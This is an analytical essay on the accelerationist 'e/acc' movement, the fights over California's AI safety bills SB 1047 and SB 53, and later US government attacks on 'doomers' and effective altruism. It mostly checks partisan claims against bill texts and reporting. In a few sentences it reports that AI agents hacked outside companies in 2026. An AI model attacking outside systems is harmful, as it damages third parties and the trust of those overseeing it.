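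These are all interviews, and someone who is patient in interviews can still be vicious on X. A fair comparison would need a large sample of his posts from before and after December 2023. His own remarks suggest that his tone stayed the same, since he was still defending it as effective even though some people find it "too populist". He also said that people who had been depressed about AI write to him privately to thank him, and that opponents who meet him find "this warm Canadian" and sometimes change their minds. He complained that this was tiring and "not very scalable".

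When one of the filmmakers asked how the exposure had changed things, Verdon talked for several minutes about Google, the pandemic and the early audio rooms without mentioning Forbes. In 2023 he had feared that people would use his name to silence him. In 2026 he described himself as helping to steer American policy, so any attempts to silence him had apparently not worked very well. Near the end, he said he would like to upload his mind to a computer, but that he already tweeted enough for someone to train a model of Beff, and that he thought a few Beff Jezos bots already existed.

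## California's SB 1047 in 2024: attacks on the bill's authors and advisers

Guillaume Verdon often said that e/acc had no formal organisation, but he sits on the board of Alliance for the Future, a Washington nonprofit whose members say they banded together to oppose "the escalating panic around AI". In 2024 the group opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. This time the people urging caution were a state senator and his advisers. Their proposals were written in the bill, so anyone could check the attacks against its text.

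Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. The final version, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that used more than 10^26 computing operations in training and cost over $100 million to train, plus some expensively modified versions of them. Developers would have had to publish a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Before release, they would also have had to assess whether the model could help cause a catastrophe, such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. According to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsors were the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California. The Center's lobbying arm helped draft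 the bill, and the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, became the adviser opponents attacked most. The legislature passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

### What opponents posted

After the state Senate passed an early version of the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May, "online vitriol exploded", according to the Politico newsletter *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024). *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) mentions "snarky memes" but doesn't describe any, and press coverage that does is hard to find. Most of the posts that journalists and newsletters preserved are wordier than memes.

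Garry Tan, who had put "e/acc" in his display name the year before, responded to a list of the bill's supporters with ties to effective altruism by writing, "EA just doing EA things." This mild joke invites people who already dislike effective altruists to reject the bill without reading it.

Brian Chau, who was executive director of Alliance for the Future, was much harsher. In From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, he attributed the bill to "unscientific Doomer billionaires" and joked that amendments had taken it from "nuking silicon valley thrice, to only nuking it twice". The post also contained useful information among the insults. Chau admitted that the amendments had improved the bill, and he quoted a congresswoman's sober objections at length.

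The harshest personal attack on record came from Daniel Jeffries, who runs an AI startup. In an X post, he called Hendrycks "charming, measured, intelligent and incredibly dangerous". He said that Hendrycks was lying about protecting open-source AI, that the lie was "100% intentional", and that Hendrycks's p(doom) was 80%. Nothing in the post ties Jeffries to e/acc. When Goldman interviewed him for Fortune, he made the ordinary policy argument that the law should deal with particular uses of AI, such as autonomous weapons and voice-cloning scams.

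In *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, policy researcher Dean Ball raised serious worries about legal liability, but he also wrote of a "doomer echo chamber" and called Wiener an "avowed statist". To explain why Wiener had listened to effective altruists, Ball noted that their main funder had given $500,000 to a housing group that sponsored one of Wiener's earlier bills. This is weak evidence of influence over AI policy. Wiener was already campaigning for more housing, so the grant mostly shows that he and the funder agreed about housing.

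Wiener told Goldman, "I did not appreciate how toxic the division is", and compared the fight to the one between the Jets and the Sharks, the gangs in *West Side Story*. Goldman objected that this made serious disagreements sound like a turf war. Wiener was describing the debate as a fight between two camps, although that kind of framing had hurt him too.

### Would developers have gone to jail?

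Y Combinator, the startup investor that Tan runs, wrote to legislators that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) quotes another critic, whom it doesn't name, saying that a new agency could "throw model developers in jail for the thoughtcrime of doing AI research".

This had a basis in the bill, which until August required developers to certify "under penalty of perjury" that they were complying. Perjury in California carries up to four years in prison, as Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* pointed out. But people commit perjury only when they state something they know to be false. If a company tested its model honestly and certified that it had met its duties, and a year later a criminal found a use nobody had thought of, the company would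 have made a mistake without lying. An executive who hid a failed test and signed the certificate anyway would have been at greater risk of prosecution.

On May 20, before Y Combinator's letter, Wiener (2024) wrote in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* that "No one gets convicted of perjury for honest mistakes". On July 1, in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz), Wiener (2024) called the firm's version "categorically false" and "a scare tactic". He was right about honest mistakes. Brookings agreed with him but noted a better objection, that an ambitious prosecutor might abuse the clause.

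Wiener removed the perjury penalty in August, and the final text lets the attorney general bring only civil cases. Chau then wrote that instead of "arresting researchers for publishing open source models" the bill would fine them "enough to bankrupt any individual or small company". The perjury clause had punished lying to the state, not publishing models. The fine for a first violation could be at most 10% of what the developer had spent on computing power to train the model, and only if the violation had caused harm or an imminent threat. The maximum for a $100 million model would have been $10 million, and few individuals or small companies spend $100 million training a model. A court could also have added damages.

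### Would the bill have banned open models?

Developers of open models publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can download and change them. Y Combinator said the bill's shutdown and testing rules "could function as a de facto ban" on publishing weights. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent Stanford computer scientist, argued in Fortune that the shutdown rule would kill open-source AI because developers can't control a model once they have released it.

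In the final text, the shutdown duty applies to training and to models "controlled by a developer", so a company that had released its weights wouldn't have had to switch off copies on other people's computers. Wiener wrote in a July letter that a recent amendment had made this "crystal clear", but it hadn't. According to Brookings, the June amendment limited the duty to derivatives that the developer controlled, but also applied it to "a covered model" without that limit. Li's reading was defensible when she published it, and the August amendments fixed the wording.

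A weaker version of the worry still applied after the fix. The final bill forbade developers to release any covered model, open or closed, that posed an "unreasonable risk" of catastrophic harm. That standard is harder to meet with an open model, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can block a user who asks how to make nerve gas, while anyone who downloads the weights can try to remove the safeguards. Brookings reports that people could do this to the leading open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. The bill could have kept the most dangerous models closed, which its supporters would consider a benefit. Ball's prediction of "the gradual death of frontier open-source AI" was defensible as a forecast, but calling the bill a "ban" was wrong, since an open model that passed its safety tests could still have been released.

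People could make the open-source case without exaggerating. Mozilla (2024), writing with EleutherAI and Hugging Face, which both support open models, accepted that safety was "a shared responsibility" and asked legislators to divide it proportionately.

Wiener also misdescribed the bill in July, when he wrote that the attorney general could sue "if and only if" a developer had neglected its safety duties and "a catastrophe then occurs". His own letter in May had said that the attorney general could also seek civil penalties and, faced with an imminent threat, stop a release. The bill was amended to require actual harm or imminent danger for penalties only in August, according to *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, a summary by Calvin, one of the sponsors' lawyers. By then, Andreessen Horowitz's chief legal officer had sent Wiener a 14-page letter complaining that some of his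 legal claims were "inconsistent with a plain reading" of the bill, as Pirate Wires reported. That criticism was fair for the July claim, whether or not it was one of those the officer meant.

### Hendrycks's stake in Gray Swan

Gray Swan, a company Hendrycks co-founded that sells tools for making AI systems safer, launched publicly on July 16, 2024. Three days later, Gorrell (2024) wrote in the Pirate Wires article *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA’s AI Bill* that Gray Swan's products "seem positioned to provide the type of auditing data the bill would require". If so, Hendrycks could have profited from a law his own organisation had helped write.

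Gorrell was right that Hendrycks ran the Center for AI Safety, that its lobbying arm was sponsoring the bill, that he had a financial stake in Gray Swan, and that the bill would have made developers pay for audits every year. But the article didn't establish that Gray Swan planned to do any of these audits. On July 25, Gray Swan (2024) denied it, saying "We are not and will not be an AI compliance auditing company" and that it took no position on the bill. It also announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser. Fortune reported that he announced the divestment himself on X.

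The company's denial doesn't fully refute the allegation. A law that made AI companies responsible for dangerous models might have led them to buy more safety tools, including Gray Swan's. But only a handful of developers were training models big enough for the bill to cover, and Gray Swan said it wanted customers of every size. We can't know how much Hendrycks would have gained. Scott Alexander, who supported the bill, estimated in Astral Codex Ten that Hendrycks's stake in Gray Swan was worth about $20 million. If that is roughly right, his decision to give it up counts against the idea that he was motivated by money.

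Alexander blamed "trolls" for turning the stake into a conflict of interest. That's unfair to Gorrell. People who help to write laws should expect journalists to ask what they own. The bill's final text itself barred members of the board overseeing the rules from having a financial interest in any company the board regulated. Gorrell's headline stated the conflict more confidently than his article, which said only that there "could" be one, but he gave readers facts they could check. Hendrycks could answer by selling or giving away his shares, and he did so within a week.

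Hendrycks had no comparable way to answer Jeffries. If a calm, intelligent manner is taken as a sign of hidden intentions, a calm, intelligent reply only makes him look worse. Jeffries was entitled to mention Hendrycks's p(doom), because someone who thinks catastrophe is likely will probably accept costlier rules to prevent it. But a high p(doom) is not evidence of lying, and someone hiding his motives would, if anything, have kept the number to himself.

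Ball handled the matter better a few weeks later. He reported the planned divestment and said the episode showed how easily conflicts of interest can arise when one person works on research, policy and a startup at once. This criticism still holds after the divestment, and it doesn't depend on Hendrycks having bad motives.

The same scrutiny should apply to the bill's opponents. Astral Codex Ten quotes a complaint that Li's Fortune article didn't mention her own billion-dollar AI startup, which Andreessen Horowitz had backed. Her argument about the shutdown rule still had a basis in the bill's text, just as the case for audits didn't depend on who owned Gray Swan, but readers of both arguments should have known about the financial interests. Alexander is a little inconsistent in treating Li's interest as a scandal and complaints about Hendrycks's as the work of trolls.

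### Who opposed the bill, and what the governor said

Opposition to the bill extended far beyond e/acc. Goldman lists investors, large technology companies, startups, open-source groups and well-known academics. The table roughly groups these opponents and compares their arguments with the reasons Newsom (2024) gave in *SB 1047 Veto Message* for refusing to sign.

| Opponents | Examples | Typical argument | In the veto message? |
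|---|---|---|---|
| e/acc supporters and allies | Alliance for the Future, Garry Tan | Doomers and effective altruists are behind the bill, and the danger is baseless | No, and Newsom disagreed that there was no problem |
| Investors | Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator | The bill threatens startups, and computing power is a poor measure of risk | Partly |
| Academics | Fei-Fei Li, Andrew Ng | The state should regulate harmful uses and protect open models | The point about uses, yes; open models, no |
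| Companies | OpenAI, Google, Meta | The rules are vague and would hold back innovation | Only the worry about innovation |

Some people belong in two rows. Tan and Marc Andreessen were investors who had used the e/acc tag, and Yann LeCun, who opposed the bill, was both a distinguished academic and Meta's chief scientist. Academics and companies were divided over the bill. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent AI researchers, supported it, as did Elon Musk's company xAI. Anthropic came to favor it after Wiener made changes the company had asked for.

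Newsom objected mainly that the bill regulated models by size and ignored how people used them. He wrote that it would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, while a small specialised model might be just as dangerous. Ng and other critics had argued for regulating uses. Y Combinator had said that computing power might not capture a model's risks, but it wanted less regulation and was unlikely to welcome rules for small models. Alexander thought nobody had opposed the bill for being too soft on small models, and he may well be right.

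Newsom also wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science". Here he sounds most like Lofgren (2024), a Democratic congresswoman from California who had told Wiener that the bill had little evidence behind it and used arbitrary thresholds. In his published reply, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) said that he respected her expertise but that some of her claims were inaccurate. Newsom differed from Lofgren in saying that California might need to act alone, while she thought catastrophic risks were a matter for the federal government.

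Newsom's veto message doesn't mention jail, open models, effective altruism, doomers or Hendrycks. He disagreed with people who "say there's no problem here to solve" and promised not to wait for a catastrophe before acting, so whatever part e/acc's supporters played in the veto, they hadn't persuaded him that the fears were silly.

A veto message gives only the reasons a governor is willing to publish. Alexander's anonymous sources, who had worked for the bill, pointed to lobbying by wealthy investors with ties to Newsom, including Tan. By their account, Andreessen Horowitz ran the most combative public campaign and got most of the attention on Twitter, but may not have had the most political clout. The sources had just lost and had reason to blame money, but it's plausible that a private conversation with the governor mattered more than memes.

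There is better evidence that the exaggerated claims changed the bill itself. Andreessen Horowitz said that developers would have to prove their models couldn't possibly be used for harm. Lovely points out in *Lies and deception* that the bill required "reasonable assurance" and stated that this didn't mean full certainty. Brookings thinks such misreadings probably helped persuade legislators to replace the phrase with "reasonable care", a lower standard. The same round of amendments also removed the perjury penalty. Some of the other changes responded to fair criticism or requests from Anthropic, so the false claims explain only part of what changed.

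The campaign doesn't seem to have turned the public against the bill. Alexander reports that Californians favoured it by 62% to 25% in a poll whose wording supporters and opponents had agreed on, though most respondents had probably never thought about the bill before being polled.

### SB 53: a milder bill or a milder tone?

After the veto, a popular house for AI programmers threw an "SB 1047 Veto Party", according to Zeff's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers* (2025). Wiener tried again in January 2025 with SB 53, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The Office of the Governor of California praised the law's "commonsense guardrails" in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025).

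The new law is much less demanding than SB 1047 would have been, and its enforcement is weaker. It requires AI companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but doesn't require them to test their models (Edwards, 2025, *California's newly signed AI law*).

Companies received SB 53 more warmly than SB 1047, though not as warmly as some accounts suggest. Brookings calls the industry's first response "cautiously supportive" and says Anthropic endorsed the bill. GovTech reports that Meta and OpenAI were among its most vocal opponents and that the industry spent heavily on lobbying late in the session. Reports on SB 53 contain nothing like Jeffries's post about Hendrycks, but journalists may have missed such posts, and nobody seems to have compared what people wrote on X about the two bills.

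A change in Wiener's tone can't explain much, because he had been polite the first time. His open letters of May and July 2024 invited critics to suggest amendments, and he had contacted Y Combinator in 2023, before he introduced the bill. *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025) reports that he appealed directly to the major AI companies in 2025, but this was more a change in whom he courted than in how he spoke.

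The way Wiener prepared SB 53 probably helped more. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom had asked a group of experts, including Li, to advise the state on powerful AI models, and Wiener drew on their report. Opponents would have found it awkward to dismiss SB 53 as a doomer project when Li, one of SB 1047's most influential critics, had worked on that report.

The milder content seems the best explanation for the companies' response. San Francisco Public Press reported that the law traded away safety and liability provisions, which companies had fought hardest in 2024. But Wiener also changed the process, so nobody can say exactly how much each change contributed. The $500 million revenue threshold may also have made scare stories harder to tell. The founder of a startup with two employees could see at once that it left her out, whereas for much of 2024 she would have had to work out whether modifying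 someone else's model made her a "developer".

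## "Doomer" in official speech: David Sacks in 2025 and the Pentagon's posts in 2026

Two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published the essay "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear" in his newsletter, Import AI. He described a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes. When people turn the light on AI, he wrote, they find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". Clark said he was afraid of the technology partly because he was optimistic about how capable it would become.

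David Sacks, who had wanted investors to replace OpenAI's directors in 2023, was by then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. He shared Clark's essay on X and accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also said the company was to blame for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups.

*Regulatory capture* means that companies bend regulation to their own advantage, for example by lobbying for paperwork that a big firm can afford and a small one can't. This accusation is more useful than "doomer" because people can check it. SB 53's revenue threshold exempted almost every startup but not Anthropic, so the law would have been a poor way to hurt small rivals. Sacks had a better case about the number of state laws, since a startup with customers everywhere may have to read fifty of them to learn that most don't apply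 to it. But that is an objection to states legislating separately, and it would be just as strong if Anthropic were sincere about the danger.

Clark told Bloomberg he found the attack perplexing. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a major Democratic donor, then called Anthropic one of the good guys, and Sacks responded by bringing up Hoffman's funding of legal action against Trump. This reminded readers which party Hoffman supported but had no bearing on SB 53. On October 21, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long statement. He pointed to the revenue threshold and said that startups were among the company's most important customers. He also listed policies on which Anthropic agreed with Trump, though these were irrelevant to whether AI is a mysterious creature.

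### "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Sacks calls his opponents the "Doomer Industrial Complex", by which he means a network of funders, campaign groups and companies that gains from fear of AI. The phrase adapts "military-industrial complex", President Eisenhower's 1961 name for the armed forces and the arms makers, who both gain from high military spending. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reports that Sacks includes organisations linked to effective altruism in this network and thinks the regulation they want could handicap the United States against its competitors.

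"Doomer" usually suggests someone who has given up. The doomers Sacks describes are nearly the opposite, since they are rich and organised and keep winning in state legislatures. A person who hears both uses may get the contradictory impression that doomers are too hopeless to act but also control California politics.

The idea of a network is partly true, since EA funders have long paid for AI safety work. But one of the best-known grants does not fit well with the theory that the network aims to hold AI back. Scribner notes that Open Philanthropy, an EA-linked funder now called Coefficient Giving, reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

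Sacks gives the network two motives. *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?* (Futrelle, 2026) summarises his claims that companies like Anthropic talk about safety so that the coming rules will disadvantage their competitors, and that the ultimate aim is "Global AI Governance", which Sacks called "a massive power grab by the bureaucratic state and globalist institutions". A company seeking profit and a movement seeking world government want different things, but they could support the same bill. The economist Bruce Yandle described such alliances in 1983 as "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists wanted to close liquor stores on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers wanted the same because they sold illegal liquor. Marc Andreessen applied the idea to AI in his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World".

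The idea explains why bad rules sometimes have respectable supporters, but the bootleggers' profits are not evidence that alcohol is harmless. It also applies to people who oppose regulation. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks has endorsed an operation costing over $100 million to promote Trump's AI agenda in the 2026 midterm elections and punish candidates who want tougher rules.

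### From a resignation to a meme

By then the Pentagon had its own quarrel with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models without restrictions. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded with a furious post, reproduced in the EA Forum thread *Department of War* (the administration's name for the Defense Department). He accused the company of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism and called its version "defective altruism". The Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might endanger military systems.

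In March a federal judge halted the designation, calling it "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation" (Albergotti, *Pentagon AI architect on the future of warfare*, 2026). The dispute continued, and government officials differed over it. In early September the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, suggested that Anthropic and Trump were "in tune", but Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of technology, then said the company was still a designated risk (FedScoop, *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues*, 2026).

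A few days later, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and announced it on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic researching pretraining, the stage when a model learns from large amounts of text, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026). He said the AI labs were gambling with people's lives. Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

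Sacks co-hosts the podcast All-In with three other investors. Basu writes that the hosts spent much of their next episode presenting the uproar over Coxon as an orchestrated "doomer" campaign. Hubinger's reply fits poorly with that theory, because a company spreading fear to win customers and favourable rules would be unlikely to want one of its senior safety researchers to tell the public it had no plan.

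On September 12, Amodei called for AI companies to "pace" the development of their most powerful models. Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed him the same day (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). The four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). They were reacting partly to a series of incidents in which AI agents had hacked outside companies.

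Chipmakers' shares fell on Monday. That day, Trump telephoned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, during a live interview at the All-In Summit, and Huang took the call on stage. Trump told him that "the robots will not be taking over" and "the whole thing is a hoax." The audience responded raucously. On social media, Trump compared fears about AI to the Russia investigation and his own impeachments, and alleged "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers", which he said pleased only China.

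The Pentagon's technology office then identified the conspiracy as effective altruism. Its X account, @DoWCTO, posted a photograph of Trump with a raised fist, captioned "Americanism, not effective altruism". In the accompanying text, the office promised that the country would "continue to be AI DOMINANT!" It also declared that the United States would "NEVER be an effective altruist country". Michael said on Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian".

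Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, treats the image as part of the administration's campaign to cast effective altruists as the enemy. Michael's office is responsible for the post, whoever designed the picture. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, thinks that Trump and other opponents of regulation wanted to discredit a much wider anxiety about AI before it led to legislation. The administration feared that it would lose ground to China and that a slowdown would hurt a stock market that AI companies had been holding up. Attacking a philosophy few voters had heard of was easier than attacking the heads of the four biggest labs at once.

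The following Saturday, Trump promised not to "hinder or stifle" the industry and announced something called an "AI Force".

### "Shrimp over families"

In the week of September 21, a memo about effective altruism circulated inside the White House. Curi and Caputo obtained it and reported in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (2026) that a political adviser to Trump who didn't work at the White House had written it. The adviser claimed that the movement had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and that it put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living", and perhaps machine minds over Americans.

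Each of these phrases is based on something that some effective altruists believe. Many give money to fight malaria in poor countries because it saves more lives there per dollar. Some pay for research into whether shrimp suffer, and for less painful ways of farming them. Others think that the interests of people who don't exist yet should count, and a few worry about the welfare of AI systems. The word "over" distorts these beliefs. Someone who takes the movement's best-known pledge gives a tenth of her income to charity and can spend the rest on her family. The memo's author presents her belief that foreigners matter too as a preference for foreigners.

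The phrase about "future hypothetical people" is especially weak in an argument about AI, because Coxon and Hubinger were worried about systems that companies were already building. If they are right, the people in danger include every American now alive.

The adviser named Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among the people who "built the network", and called their connections "The Anthropic knot". The family did have ties to EA, since Daniela Amodei's husband once led a philanthropy that funded AI safety. But the memo was wrong to put Dario Amodei at the movement's foundation. Forlini traces EA to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill launched its giving pledge.

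The memo also covered abortion, veganism and civil rights for "digital minds", without directly tying any of them to Amodei. A reader could come away strongly disliking Amodei without learning whether his company's models were safe. An unnamed source close to the administration called him "the embodiment of an ideology and globalist approach to innovation". A senior official remembered colleagues advising against a meeting with the president some months earlier because "Dario's a little too weird".

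### Does it sound like e/acc?

The official attacks resemble e/acc's posts in several ways. The label "doomer" puts Coxon, who had trained models for a living, in the same group as people who have never seen one being built. "AI DOMINANT!" is as grand as anything in Andreessen's manifesto and equally hard to check, since it leaves out what the country would dominate and how anyone could tell. "Defective altruism" is a pun on "effective altruism", as "effective accelerationism" was.

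But Beff Jezos could pass a post off as a joke or blame his persona for it. The Pentagon's post came from a government account, and Michael repeated its message on television, so he had no such excuse and doesn't seem to have wanted one.

The Pentagon's posts are also grand in a different way from Beff's notes. The notes are about energy, galaxies and minds that might outgrow biology, and countries hardly matter in them, while the Pentagon was writing about one country's lead over another. Andreessen is somewhere in between, because his manifesto has a passage on keeping America and its allies strong. The memo's author accused effective altruists of caring too much about machine minds, but Beff's notes had welcomed such minds, so the complaint applies at least as much to Beff.

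e/acc's joke about EA also worked because its readers knew what EA was. Most Americans don't. Someone who had never heard of the movement could easily have read "Americanism, not effective altruism" as a statement that the Defense Department was against helping people efficiently.

The most important difference is power. Founders could ignore Beff when he told them to keep effective altruists off their boards. The Pentagon can refuse to do business with a company, and it had already tried to shut Anthropic out. In October, Trump called AI holdouts "THE ENEMY" (Kyrylenko, 2026, *Trump Declares AI Holdouts "THE ENEMY" As Washington Targets Tech Critics*). Andreessen had used the same word in 2023, but he had no authority over the military.

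### Where the style came from

Verdon, the man behind Beff, says that his side won, which encourages the perhaps too tidy view that a joke from 2022 spread from Twitter to the Pentagon in four years.

The personal ties between e/acc and the administration are loose. Andreessen, who once had "e/acc" in his profile, sits on the president's council of science advisers, which Sacks co-chairs. David Friedberg, who hosts the All-In podcast with Sacks, is also a member. Basu calls Trump's policy "accelerationist" and All-In one of the best places to observe that mood, but never mentions e/acc. Nothing shows that Sacks belonged to the movement or got his opinions from it.

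Michael's career suggests that his impatience with caution has an older source than Beff. He joined the voice-recognition company Tellme Networks in 1999 and helped run it until Microsoft bought it for about $800 million, according to a profile in Fortune (2026). He credits his move into startups to *The Innovator's Dilemma*, a 1990s business book about why successful companies lose to newcomers.

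The wording can be compared more directly.

| Official or semi-official wording | Closest earlier wording | Who used it |
|---|---|---|
| "Americanism, not effective altruism" | "Americanism, not globalism" | Trump, at the 2016 Republican convention |
| "NEVER be an effective altruist country" | "America will never be a socialist country" | Trump, in his 2019 State of the Union address |
| "The whole thing is a hoax" | "Russia hoax" | Trump, since his first term |
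| "Doomer Industrial Complex" | "military-industrial complex" | Eisenhower, in 1961 |
| "built the AI-doom pipeline" | "Infiltrate. Subvert. Co-opt." | Beff, in November 2023 |

The wording in the first two rows is very close. Whoever wrote the Pentagon's posts took Trump's own sentences and replaced globalism and socialism with effective altruism. "Doomer" had spread far beyond e/acc by 2026, so its appearance in the fourth row is little evidence of who passed it on. "Decel", the word most closely associated with the movement, does not appear in any of this material. Only the last row suggests e/acc, through its accusation of a hidden plan rather than its wording.

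The administration had also long been posting memes. PolitiFact found that Trump's AI-generated posts increased from the start of his second term. In the first two months of that term, he shared images of himself roaring beside a lion and conducting an orchestra. By June 2026 his feed had become "a cascade of memes" that mocked his rivals and glorified him, according to AFP's *'Strategic distraction?' Trump ramps up AI memes ahead of midterms* (2026). A picture of the president with his fist in the air is in keeping with these posts.

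In January 2026 the White House posted an altered photograph of an arrest and then called it a meme. David Rand, who studies information science at Cornell University, told Fortune (2026) that this looked like an attempt to pass the image off as a joke and "shield them from criticism". Supporters of e/acc had also used jokes for deniability, but so do many other people online, and there's no sign that the White House learned it from the movement.

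The look of the posts and most of their language probably came from Trump and his staff. The choice of target is harder to trace. Sacks had been attacking effective altruism for several years, and Futrelle describes Breitbart and the New York Post taking up his theory. In May 2026, the Breitbart columnist John Nolte warned about EA's "sinister globalist goal". The Pentagon's contract dispute with Anthropic also gave Hegseth a reason to attack the movement seven months before the meme. e/acc plausibly contributed too, since it helped to make EA a familiar villain among technology investors in 2022 and 2023, and some of those investors later advised the president. Nobody has documented a more direct contribution.

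Another reason to doubt that the White House had become part of e/acc is some staff members' reported distrust of the kind of Californians among whom e/acc developed. Curi and Caputo describe the many Floridians there as suspicious of Anthropic for employing too many liberals and "strange Californians".

### Denials and defences

Anthropic's leaders were denying that it was an EA company well before the memo. In 2025 Daniela Amodei told Wired, "I don't identify with that terminology", and Amanda Askell, a philosopher who works on the character of Anthropic's models, said that EA was "not a theme of the organization". Dario Amodei has insisted in interviews that he isn't a member of the EA movement.

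The denials appear to be true but slightly incomplete. Scribner points out that Time magazine found deep ties to EA among Anthropic's early employees and funders. It seems fair to say that EA helped create the company, though its leaders don't call themselves effective altruists. The denials could do little to counter the memo, because its author was judging Amodei by his relatives and acquaintances. They also imply that being an effective altruist would be embarrassing.

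Peter Singer, the philosopher whose work inspired effective altruism, had no reason to distance himself from it. Singer (2026), in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*, writes that donors following the advice of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, have directed $1.4 billion to charities that should save over 340,000 lives. He contrasts this with the administration's cuts to foreign aid. This is a strong answer to "shrimp over families", because a movement that saves so many children can't be indifferent to families, but it doesn't help decide whether AI is dangerous.

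Singer argues that effective altruists warned a decade ago that AI systems might not do what people wanted, and that recent hacks by AI agents have proved them right. The hacks support that warning, but they give less support to the claim Trump called a hoax, that AI could wipe out humanity. Singer says he isn't an "AI doomer" himself. But he credits effective altruists with inspiring the heads of AI labs to call for a slower pace, which is close to what the memo's author meant by a "pipeline", though Singer is grateful for that influence and the memo's author isn't.

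Singer also mentions Trump's low approval rating and says that most people who know EA's ideas support them. Neither point shows who is right. Sacks could just as easily have posted Singer's remark that the attackers "reveal more about themselves" than about their targets.

Concern about AI didn't follow party lines. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that more than 60 of Trump's supporters, including his former strategist Steve Bannon, signed a letter asking him to examine and approve the most powerful models before their release. Effective altruists were involved in the origins of Humans First, the group behind the letter, so some of Trump's allies suspected that it was a front for them. That suspicion is reasonable to investigate, but Bannon is a nationalist who has fought "globalists" for years, and it would be odd to conclude that he had secretly been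 working for them.

The White House had also taken the danger more seriously in the spring. In May, Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials enough that they considered having the government review powerful models before release. Trump weakened the 90-day review plan after Sacks and industry leaders warned that it could slow American labs while China caught up. Officials could have changed their minds between May and September, but they probably wouldn't have considered such a review if they had thought the danger was a hoax in May.

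Dislike of EA crossed party lines too. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs are "crazy" and "dangerous". Futrelle, writing in the left-wing magazine The Nation, mocked Trump's campaign and thought EA's real excesses were far worse than its worries about AI.

### Musk and Altman on the wrong side

In September, Musk and Altman agreed with Amodei in asking for a slowdown, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Musk had once praised Beff's memes, and e/acc's supporters had rallied to Altman in 2023, so this alliance doesn't fit the story of doomers against builders. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported a split among technology companies, with Huang among those still arguing for AI's benefits.

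Sacks's older accusation explains why four rivals agreed within nine hours better than the Pentagon's does. If the leading labs wanted to protect themselves from competitors, they might well agree to slow down together and ask the government to make everyone else do the same. Regulators should read any proposal from them with this in mind. But a general slowdown would also cost the labs money and could let Chinese companies catch up, so it is a risky way to protect a lead. Effective altruism explains much less. Musk runs his own AI company and was on friendly terms with e/acc for years, so the term would only cover him if it meant anyone who was worried about AI.

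Even a single company could have people on both sides. In November, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reported that more than 80 influencers had probably taken money to promote articles favourable to the AI industry, including attacks on "AI doomers". Most didn't disclose it. One post, labelled as an ad, named Build American AI, a group connected to Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz and Greg Brockman. The ad doesn't show that the group paid for the attacks on doomers, but the group had been spending money to support the industry's side. Brockman was the president of OpenAI, whose chief executive had just asked everyone to slow down.

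## How AI safety advocates answered, and their own memes and insults

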